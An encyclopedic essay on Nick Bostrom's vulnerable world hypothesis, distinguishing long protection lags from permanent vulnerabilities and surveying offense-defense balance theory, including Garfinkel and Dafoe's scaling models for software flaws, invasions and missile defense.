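# Technological Vulnerabilities That Last: When Protection Comes Late or Destruction Keeps the Advantage

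## Civilizational vulnerabilities and the two ways they can last

A civilizational vulnerability is a level of technology at which the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless people greatly change how the world polices and governs itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea and most of its vocabulary. Some vulnerabilities would be brief because someone would soon find a defense. Others would last, because protection might take decades or centuries longer to develop than the means of destruction, or because adequate protection might never be possible. Bostrom discussed these lasting vulnerabilities in only a sentence or two.

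### Easy nukes

Bostrom opens with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that they had instead learned that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two panes of glass.

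In Bostrom's story, Szilard cannot keep the discovery secret. If he says nothing, his colleagues will make it too, and if he explains why they should stop publishing, he spreads it. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, students will speculate about why their field has vanished, employees will let information slip, and physicists abroad will make the discovery themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass, batteries and magnets, enforcing the rules with police raids and summary executions. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors still remember how the bombs work, so the destruction starts again once their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass.

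In 1933, nothing obvious ruled out easily made nuclear weapons. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) priced the energy of a nuclear explosion at wholesale electricity rates and got roughly $50,000 per kiloton. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton, including development. The obstacle is the fissile material rather than the energy, and that material is scarce because of luck in nuclear physics.

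### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful, as nuclear weapons turned out to be. A black ball would be a technology that by default ruins the civilization that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The present world is in that condition, which has three features:

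- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that nearly everybody condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

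Bostrom counts an outcome as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 percent or less. Bostrom also considered a higher threshold, human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but set it aside for most purposes because he wanted to know how bad the default outcome must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government. He thought an outcome well short of extinction would be bad enough.

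He sorts vulnerabilities by the way the destruction comes about:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"). A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off here: if five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape, but if the same effort yields a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world is vulnerable.
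- Type 2a ("safe first strike"). Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whoever struck first could have wiped out the other side's arsenal, so that mutual fear might have been enough to start the war.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"). A great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. The example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of 3.
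- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"). A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people devastate civilization by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, until the planet is gone. He stresses that physicists' analysis gives this a completely negligible chance.

### Opening, closing and stabilization

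A vulnerability opens when the destructive capability arrives, which in the easy nukes story is the day somebody discovers the trick with the glass. It can close if technology advances until it is "reasonably affordable" to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if technology regresses until nobody can produce the explosions. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world becomes what Bostrom calls "permanently vulnerable". He adds in passing that there may be no protective technology against real nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives this some support by noting that the United States spent heavily on a missile shield during the Cold War and never got an impermeable one.

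The color of a ball is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is, because the danger depends on what else people have. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is far easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), a critique of Bostrom, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok similarly argues that if protection against nuclear explosions had come before easy nukes, that ball would have changed color and no vulnerability would have opened. A vulnerability can therefore close even if the destructive capability still exists.

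People may also avoid catastrophe while the vulnerability remains open. Bostrom calls the world stabilized with respect to a given vulnerability when it has left the semi-anarchic default condition in such a way that no actual catastrophe follows. He suggests much stronger preventive policing and global governance as ways to achieve this, so he says the hypothesis does not imply doom. But the destructive capability still exists in a stabilized world, which must keep its new arrangements working until protection arrives, if it ever does. Once the vulnerability has closed, policing and government can return to what they were before.

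### Where better timing stops helping

The obvious response is to develop the protection first. Bostrom had already proposed this principle in *Existential Risks* (2002) as differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous and harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Even if people will eventually develop every technology they can, they can still influence the order. Where protection cannot come first, a shorter gap between the danger and the protection gives other countermeasures, or luck, a better chance of helping civilization survive. A one-month delay could matter if a dangerous technology brings a significant risk every month until defenses are ready.

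Bostrom favors improving outbreak monitoring and the detection of secret weapons programs, and avoiding laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, later applied the idea to innovation policy, using low-emission technologies as an example of how relative timing can reduce a harm.

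Bostrom writes that differential technological development "does not on its own offer a solution" for vulnerabilities that persist over long periods. He means cases in which adequate protection is much harder to develop than the corresponding means of destruction, and cases "where destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity". He defines technological maturity in an endnote as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature near the highest level anyone could ever feasibly reach. As a reader who replied to Tabarrok's essay pointed out, a civilization can be mature without having discovered every possible technology, and without everyone in it having the maximum possible powers.

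The principle has limits. A change in research priorities might move an invention by a few years. If protection would otherwise arrive sixty years after destruction, bringing it forward by five still leaves a gap of fifty-five years. If no protection is possible, there is nothing to accelerate, and delaying the destructive technology only postpones the vulnerability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies the same limit in AI policy, where a strategy of speeding up defense "may be hopeless" if some future technologies are much easier to weaponize than to defend against.

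### A long lag, or no protection at all

The protection lag is the time between a destructive capability becoming available and adequate protection being in place. Let *D* be the date at which the capability reaches the actors who might misuse it, and *P* the date at which protection is in place. The lag is then *P* − *D*. If it is zero or negative, the vulnerability never opens. A lasting vulnerability is one of the following:

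1. *P* exists, but comes long after *D*. The lag is long and finite.
2. *P* does not exist. No attainable technology, up to and including technological maturity, gives adequate protection at an affordable cost.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos touches on both ways a vulnerability can last. Writing about biotechnology, he expects offense to be "first and stronger" and defense "later and weaker". "Later" describes a lag, while "weaker" describes a shortfall that might remain however long one waits.

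In the two definitions, a defense is "in place" once it is deployed and working, and *P* is the date when that happens. Tabarrok argued that humanity is safe if it draws a black ball and its antidote at the same moment. The same reader objected that discovering a technology is not deploying it: a weapon may need only one use in one place, while the defense may have to work everywhere and all the time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) shows how many steps may be needed before a defense is deployed. Unless people can get a vaccine before exposure, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and distribute and administer them, all before the disease takes hold.

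Protection is adequate only if defenders can afford it. In answer to the objection, Tabarrok restated his definition of an antidote as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both arrive together. Against a virus that costs an attacker $5 per infection, he suggests, one might need a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. If defending against an attack costs ten times as much as mounting it, destruction has the advantage, but defenders with a thousand times the attacker's money may still cope. Bostrom's phrase about destruction having the advantage at maturity is therefore slightly too broad. A vulnerability is permanent when the best protection people can afford still leaves the expected damage unacceptable.

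Bostrom does not say how many years a lag in protection must last to count as "long", and a single number would make little sense. It is more reasonable to judge the lag against how soon devastation would come if nothing else changed. In his scenario of the moderately easy doomsday pathogen, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, so a twenty-year lag would be about as bad as an endless one. A type-2b harm that builds up over a century leaves far more time for protection to arrive.

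A defense might be consistent with physics and still be unattainable because no search would ever find it. Nielsen suspects that most of the technologies the universe allows will never be discovered, because the space of possibilities is exponentially large and no intelligence could search more than a tiny fraction of it. A vulnerability whose only defenses would never be found belongs with those that have no *P*.

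#### Why the two look alike from inside

People living between *D* and *P* see the same things as people in a world without a *P*: a weapon, no adequate defense, and research that has not yet succeeded. Each further year of failure is only weak evidence that protection is impossible, because a long lag would also produce years of failure.

Sotos describes a case in which the two ways are hard to tell apart even in theory. Suppose living things have a million weak points, each open to a different attack, and tailoring a defense to each takes one year. Each attack can be countered within a year, but attackers who keep moving to the next weak point can keep civilization exposed for a million years. He compares this to the stocks of "zero day exploits" that some organizations keep, which are ways into computer systems for which defenders have no fix yet. He does not consider a million an absurd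 figure, since the influenza A virus has about 14,000 nucleotides, the letters of its genetic code, which allows some 880 million variants with two letters changed. He grants that only a tiny fraction of these would behave differently or look different to the immune system.

Whether this is a series of short lags or one lasting vulnerability depends on what counts as the capability. The lag is a year for each separate pathogen, but for engineered pathogens as a class it lasts until someone exhausts the list or finds a defense that works against everything on it. The class seems the better unit for judging whether civilization is safe, since an attacker needs only one pathogen on the list that still works.

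An argument from first principles could in theory settle early whether a usable defense can exist. Sotos offers one speculative candidate. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings, and if the only defense against some attack were to switch off that responsiveness, no usable defense would exist. Sotos leaves it to future biology to determine whether such an attack is possible.

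#### Why the difference matters

If the lag before protection arrives is finite, emergency measures have an end date, even if nobody knows it, and funding protective research brings it closer. If no protection is possible, the measures have to stay in place indefinitely, and research can bring partial relief at best. People who mistake a permanent vulnerability for a temporary one will build safeguards that are meant to lapse. The opposite mistake may lead them to accept permanently a degree of surveillance that they needed for only, say, fifty years.

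The best speed of progress also depends on which way a vulnerability lasts. Tabarrok argues that faster progress is safer because it shortens the time between drawing a black ball and drawing its antidote. This works if the lag is finite. Doubling the pace of all research cuts a forty-year lag to twenty years, which halves the exposure if the risk per year stays the same. In his extreme case, an urn holds just two balls, a black one and a white one that is its antidote. Drawing both at once removes the danger, assuming the antidote comes ready for use.

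But he reaches that conclusion by assuming that technological maturity is safe, so that only certain orders of discovery are dangerous and every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. That assumption rules out permanent vulnerabilities. If a black ball has no antidote, drawing faster only brings it sooner. When pressed, Tabarrok said he could not disprove the belief that some technology is incompatible with civilization in all contexts, though it did not seem right to him.

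### What counts as protective technology

The definitions are easy to apply to vaccines and missile shields. Other defenses are harder to classify, but for most of them it helps to ask whether the defense would keep the damage acceptable while the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. If it works only because the world has left that condition, it stabilizes the vulnerability but does not close it.

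Surveillance shows why the test is necessary. Bostrom defines "technology" broadly enough to cover institutional designs and ideas as well as machines, so a worldwide monitoring system could be classed as protective technology. Few vulnerabilities would then count as permanent, and the "unless" in the hypothesis would lose most of its meaning. It is better to classify monitoring by what it does. Outbreak monitoring, which Bostrom lists among the protective technologies, is useful under almost any government. His most extreme proposal, a camera and microphone around every citizen's neck, protects people only because the state has gained the power to intercept anybody at any time, which is an exit from the default condition.

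Deterrence is harder to classify. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces, especially missile submarines, that could survive a first strike and retaliate, and many strategists think this did a good deal to keep the peace. Such forces remove the incentive to fire first, which is part of what defines a type-2a vulnerability, so they can close one even though they don't limit the damage once missiles are launched. The vulnerability can also reopen. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Navy knew where the Soviet submarines were, and he notes that better sensors and data processing may now be undermining smaller arsenals. Deterrence fails against type-1 vulnerabilities because members of the apocalyptic residual will go ahead even if they are certain to be caught.

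Much the same reasoning applies to type 2b. Cheap clean energy would remove the incentive to burn fossil fuels, and geoengineering could limit warming. Either could close the vulnerability, so Bostrom has to assume that clean energy is expensive and geoengineering infeasible for his climate example to threaten civilization.

Shelters and dispersal pass the test if they are cheap and widespread. Tabarrok suggests buildings made of advanced materials that could withstand explosions, and vehicles powered by the easy nukes themselves that would let people live very far apart. Whether such defenses are enough depends on the threshold for devastation. Deep shelters for a few thousand people could prevent extinction, which would satisfy the stricter version of the hypothesis, but they would not prevent the deaths of 15 percent of humanity. Dispersal might save nearly everyone, but if giving up cities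 cut world GDP by more than half for over a decade, the defense would itself count as civilizational devastation.

Settling other planets can protect the species without protecting any particular population. Sotos counts a civilization on several planets as several civilizations, each with its own chance of destroying itself, because a single attack need not reach them all. On that view, settlement leaves the people of Earth as exposed as before, but it reduces the share of humanity that one catastrophe can kill. With enough planets, that share would drop below 15 percent. Settlements also take a long time to establish. Tabarrok had argued that if space settlement normally comes after a technology for altering whole planets, faster progress makes that technology less dangerous. The reader replied that people could invent both in the same year and still die from the planet-altering one, because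 no self-sustaining settlement would exist yet.

#### Regress, accidents and asteroids

Technological regress can close a vulnerability by removing the destructive capability, but Bostrom notes an exception in which many finished nuclear weapons outlast the industry that could make new ones. The world's stock peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A society that inherited even a small part of such a stock, but none of the factories or laboratories, could still cause destruction after losing its means of developing protection, so its protection lag would have grown. The vulnerability would last until people had used up the weapons or the weapons no longer worked. Even a complete regress is only an interruption if the knowledge survives or research resumes.

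Type-0 accidents hardly fit the scheme. In the pure case the discovery and the disaster are the same event, so *D* is also the date of devastation and any *P* after it is too late. Protection would have to be in place beforehand, against a danger nobody knows about. The nearest substitute is a good calculation. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Calculations ordered by Robert Oppenheimer indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 bore them out. The calculations for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 were wrong. Scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons because they overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

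A hidden harm could instead build up slowly. Bostrom imagines an industrial chemical, similar to the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, with large, delayed effects on the climate. A delay of decades would give people some time to notice the harm and find a remedy.

The danger from asteroids is older than any technology, and technology closes this vulnerability rather than opening it, once people can deflect an object on course for Earth. Bostrom calls this a natural vulnerability. In a sense it has had an enormous protection lag, which humanity has survived because large impacts are rare. A deflection system that is good enough stays good enough, because asteroids do not adapt to it. Engineered threats give less reason for hope, because human attackers can look for whatever the defense has missed.

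### Whether the hypothesis is true

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and adds that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe took the same position two years later in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021).

Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and even a catastrophe would not show that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts it with a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

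Nielsen questions the common assumption that our world is friendly by describing a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nothing burns there, and its inhabitants would find fire implausible until their chemistry was quite advanced. Then somebody would discover that a little oxygen and an intense spark can ignite the sand, and that magnesium burns hot enough to draw more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. Nielsen says he has done only basic sanity checks on the chemistry. In his firmer, historical example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said the atomic bomb would "never go off". Both examples show that experts can be surprised in this way, but not how likely the next surprise is.

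The claim that some vulnerability will last is stronger than the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis would be true if a black ball devastated civilization within months of its discovery, even if protection was only three years away. The case for lasting vulnerabilities therefore needs separate evidence about how hard particular attacks are to carry out and to defend against.

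## Measuring whether attack or defense has the advantage

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. This dilemma arises when a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe. States can all be fairly secure at once if defense has the advantage, but if attack does, even a state that wants only to keep what it has may do best by expanding. The concept is a starting point for judging whether a vulnerability will last, although Jervis and most of his successors were thinking about armies and frontiers.

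### A measure for conquest

Jervis described the balance in two ways, by comparing what spending on attack achieves with what spending on defense achieves, and by how much a side gains from moving first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most later writers kept only the spending comparison. They quote a 1995 definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has invested $1 million in defense. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, similarly compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

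*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) suggests another measure, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. Van Evera thought conquest was almost never easier than defense, so when he called a period "offense dominant" he meant only that conquest was easier than usual.

All these definitions concern taking territory, but a civilizational vulnerability is about destruction, and nuclear weapons show how different the two can be. Van Evera wrote that thermonuclear weapons gave the defense an "overwhelming advantage". *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) called the nuclear revolution probably the best example of a case that at least comes close to defense dominance. Both reasoned that a state that conquers a nuclear power can expect nuclear retaliation, so conquest is hard because nuclear weapons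 make destruction easy. In this sense, a world can be "defense-dominant" even though people cannot protect their cities.

Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid this confusion by defining the offense-defense balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so one weapon can have several balances. For a lasting vulnerability, the relevant objective is civilizational devastation, and the actors may include the apocalyptic residual.

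### Success as a function of investment

In place of a single ratio, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

*E*[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is now the defender's investment, and *S* is a measure of success, such as area captured or the number of missiles that hit. Investment can be measured in dollars, capabilities such as armored divisions, or the utility each side gives up. Lost utility is often the most relevant to strategy, but dollars are much easier to count.

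Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two metrics from the function. The first, ratio-for-success, fixes a level of success *s* and asks how little the attacker could invest to expect it:

ratio-for-success = *D* ÷ (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*)

A higher number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third, because the defender's spending is now the numerator. The second metric, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio of investments instead. If the defender invests *r* times as much as the attacker, the attacker's expected success is *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*).

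Both metrics can change as *D* grows, even if the weapons stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this scaling. Lynn-Jones's definition assumes a constant ratio, so if an attacker needs at least $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, it must need at least $6 million to beat a $2 million one. Glaser and Kaufmann's version allows the ratio to vary with what the defender has actually deployed.

A wall along half of a country's border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, since attackers can go through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border. Germany attacked through that border in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so they think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

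### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest model concerns zero days, the software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains *N* flaws. Each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none are left, and the two sides search independently. The attacker's expected number of zero days is:

*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

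The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, more searching on both sides helps the attacker, because two small random samples from the same ten flaws usually overlap little. After the halfway point, it helps the defender, because few flaws remain for the defender to miss. Ratio-for-success shows the same pattern. To expect one zero day, an attacker needs 1.25 units of effort against a defender who uses 2, 2 units against a defender who uses 5, and all 10 against a defender who uses 9. If the defender uses more than 9, no amount of attacker effort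 is enough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. In their invasion model, the attacker masses troops at a few points on a front, while the defender, who does not know where the attack will come, spreads troops evenly. Suppose the front has ten points, neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops at a point, and the attacker needs more than a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each side has two units, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, faces 0.2 units at each, and gets a total of 1.2 units through after losses. If each side has four units, only 0.8 get through. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attacking troops get through.

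Van Evera had noticed the same reversal in history, writing that large armies help the offense until they are big enough to cover a whole frontier, as on the western front in the First World War, where neither side could go around the other. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies could still concentrate troops because a long disinformation campaign made the Germans guard many possible landing sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably.

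Behind both models is a more general one, in which the attacker can use many separate routes, or attack vectors, and each side covers some of them. The routes are flaws in the software model and points on the front in the invasion model. Four conditions are together enough to produce OD-scaling, although it could also arise without them:

- **Local defense superiority.** If the defender covers a route as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing. A patched flaw is no longer a way in.
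- **Defensive saturation.** Above some level of investment, the defender covers every route this fully.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker probably has much better coverage than the defender on at least one route, and achieves something there.
- **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it achieves almost nothing on every route, and it achieves something if it does so on any one of them.

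Gap exploitation explains why attackers gain at first. The other three conditions explain why their success eventually falls toward zero.

These conditions also help distinguish a long protection lag from a permanent vulnerability. If all four hold but there are a great many routes, defenders will eventually win, though perhaps only after a very long time. In the software model, if there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker expects to have 9.9 zero days. If each side finds 20, the attacker expects 19.6, so the defender's work has achieved almost nothing. The attacker's position keeps improving until each side finds 500 flaws. In Sotos's example of a million biological weak points, the turning point would come at half a million. People living before the turning point would see every advance in capability make them less safe, even though later advances would reverse the trend.

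A vulnerability may be permanent if the defender can never reach saturation at an affordable cost. It may also be permanent if local defense superiority fails, because covering every route doesn't help if even the best possible defense can't stop the attack. Aggregative success can fail even when the defense on each route looks nearly perfect. If one attack in a million gets through on each route, an attacker who can try a million routes should still expect one success.

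### Missiles and the missing condition

Missile defense looks similar to the other two cases, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to scale differently. Their example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. They use a standard model in which the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* missiles. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. When *D*/*A* is a whole number, the expected number of hits is:

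*E*[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose that every surviving missile hits (*Q* = 1), that interceptors work 80 percent of the time (*P* = 0.8), and that the defender has one interceptor for each missile. On average, ten missiles then produce two hits, and a hundred produce twenty. The number of hits grows in proportion to the two arsenals, while the share of missiles that hit stays at 20 percent. Measured by that share, the balance between attack and defense is unchanged, but twenty hits do more damage to a ship or a city than two, even though the attacker had to fire more missiles to achieve them.

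The ship's defense has local superiority, because an interceptor that hits its target stops the missile, but it lacks defensive saturation. To reach saturation, the ship would need enough interceptors to block every path a missile could take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. A real ship can also store and launch only a limited number. Without saturation, some missiles always get through, and growth on both sides increases their number.

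As both arsenals grow, the attacker also needs fewer missiles per interceptor to do the same expected damage. With the same values of *P* and *Q*, an attacker can expect two hits with 10 missiles against 10 interceptors, 50 against 100, or 250 against 750. The defender has one interceptor per missile in the first case and three in the last.

Interceptors can still be useful. If the attacker has only ten missiles and cannot build more, one interceptor per missile leaves 2 expected hits, two leave 0.4, and three leave 0.08. A rich defender may therefore be able to cope with a small arsenal, even though defense loses ground when both sides grow. A real system's success also depends on decoys, warning time and much else that the model leaves out. The difference between a fixed arsenal and a growing one matters for type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few members of the apocalyptic residual face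 defenders with far more money. The outcome there depends on whether the attackers can increase their effort cheaply enough to keep up.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible against swarms of attacking drones. Defensive drones can hover in one place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. If the defender could have enough drones to fill the airspace around a target, larger swarms would help the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

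### When one success is too many

Expected success is a poor measure if a single success would be devastating. In the software example, raising effort to nine on each side reduces the attacker's expected number of zero days from its peak of 2.5 to 0.9. But if each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws, there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. The chance of having at least one zero day therefore falls only from 99.6 percent at the peak to 90 percent. The defender removes the danger only with the last unit of effort, which finds the tenth flaw.

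The missile model raises the same problem. With ten missiles and one interceptor for each, the defense has about an 11 percent chance of stopping them all. With a hundred missiles and a hundred interceptors, the chance falls to about one in five billion. Naval officers might reasonably plan around average damage if a ship can survive a hit or two. For a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, the relevant *S* is the probability of at least one success, and the conditions have to hold much more strictly. "Almost nothing" on each route is good enough only if the combined risk across all routes is also small.

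The models also cover only a single round in which both sides use everything they have, so they leave out reinforcements, second salvos and attackers who learn from a failure. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the direction of scaling, but they have not explored this in depth. Even if they are right, repetition can matter for safety, because attackers may be able to keep trying after they fail, and a civilization may not recover if its defense fails once.

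The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. If programmers add ten flaws a year and defenders find nine, the backlog grows by one each year, so the contest never reaches saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that defense would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

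Defenders would benefit more if both sides found the same flaws, because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this may happen if everyone uses similar automated tools. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that such overlap was rare, and that defensive searching therefore did little to reduce the flaws attackers could use. This agrees with the model at low levels of effort, where the two sides seldom find the same flaws. How much their findings overlap in real software is an empirical question.

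### Whether anyone can measure it

Critics of offense-defense theory have long said that nobody can measure the balance. Lynn-Jones, who is sympathetic to the theory, agrees that measurement is extremely difficult, but compares it to measuring inflation, where a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods still shows a trend. He proposes a similar measure for conventional war, based on exercises at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would get a fixed budget to buy any existing weapons at current prices. The attacker would get larger and larger budgets until the attack succeeded, say, 90 percent of the time. Repeating the exercise each year would show which way technology was moving the balance.

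His proposal excludes nuclear weapons because they might give the defender an absolute advantage. That is sensible if the question is who can take territory, but it leaves out the kind of weapon that matters most for devastation. The method would be even less useful for judging a future technology, because weapons that nobody has invented have no current prices, and nobody could responsibly run repeated trials with a real pandemic. Estimates for lasting vulnerabilities have to come from models, partial tests and analogies, so they will be less certain than the ones the critics already distrust.

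Glaser and Kaufmann replied that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance. Scholars also disagree about what to include. Van Evera counts military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments and alliances as well as technology. The political scientist Richard Betts complained that this produced a "gross megavariable", and other critics said that such a broad definition made the link between easy conquest and war true by definition. But technology on its own may explain too little. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and challenged the conventional view that some innovations favor attack and others defense. Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop trying to define "the" balance and accept that they have several theories.

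*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get through every layer of defense. These can both be true of the same network. Four independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts let through only one attempt in ten thousand, but an attacker who can easily make a million attempts should expect about a hundred to succeed. Lohn doubts that assessing a single overall balance is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it more useful to ask how a new technology would change the existing situation.

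These objections are more damaging to a theory of why wars start than to the study of lasting vulnerabilities. Researchers don't need a single number for the whole international system to ask whether affordable defenses could keep a particular kind of attack below the threshold for devastation. The factors Betts wanted to exclude may belong in the estimate, because some defenses depend on competent hospitals or loyal staff. The estimate should still exclude strong policing and global government, which stabilize a vulnerability rather than close it.

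### Whether more defense is always better

Even if people could correctly measure every balance between attack and defense, strengthening a defense might not make the world safer. In 2026 an essay on the blog The Course Correct criticized "naive defensive acceleration", its author's term for the idea that safety depends mainly on developing defensive technologies faster. The author expects faster development to do some good but thinks people concerned about catastrophic risks rely on it too much and pay too little attention to alliances and the institutions that investigate and stop threats.

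The essay's example uses two invented countries, Countryland and Nationplace. Attacking Nationplace costs Countryland three times as much as it costs Nationplace to defend itself, a ratio of 3:1 in favor of defense. When Nationplace attacks, the ratio is 1:6 because Countryland is badly exposed. Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls a compound balance of 1:2. Both countries then have reason to prefer attack, even Countryland, because attacking would put it at less of a disadvantage than waiting.

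Countryland builds walls along its borders, which improves its defensive ratio from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. Both countries now do better by defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly transmissible biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The essay puts the new balance between Countryland and Stateground at 1:50 and takes the geometric mean of this and the 3:1. The result is roughly 1:4 in favor of attack, so a purely defensive project has made the whole system more dangerous.

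The numbers are invented, and walls that reliably stop an epidemic are hard to imagine, but the mechanism is plausible because the danger some weapons pose to their users partly restrains their use. A state that secretly vaccinated only its own population would remove this restraint, while a vaccine available everywhere would also protect the possible victims. Averaging the balances across conflicts also hides what matters most for civilization, because a strong defense in one conflict does not make up for possible devastation in another. The author says that how best to combine the balances is an open question, and suggests that people might care whether any single conflict crosses a dangerous threshold.

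The argument about compound balances is less relevant to type-1 vulnerabilities. The essay grants that with lone-wolf bioterrorism it makes sense to treat the "good guys" as always the defenders. These defenders don't have to worry that a terrorist will see better hospitals as preparation for a first strike. With type-2a vulnerabilities, where states fear one another, defenses can be threatening because they may protect a state that attacks first.

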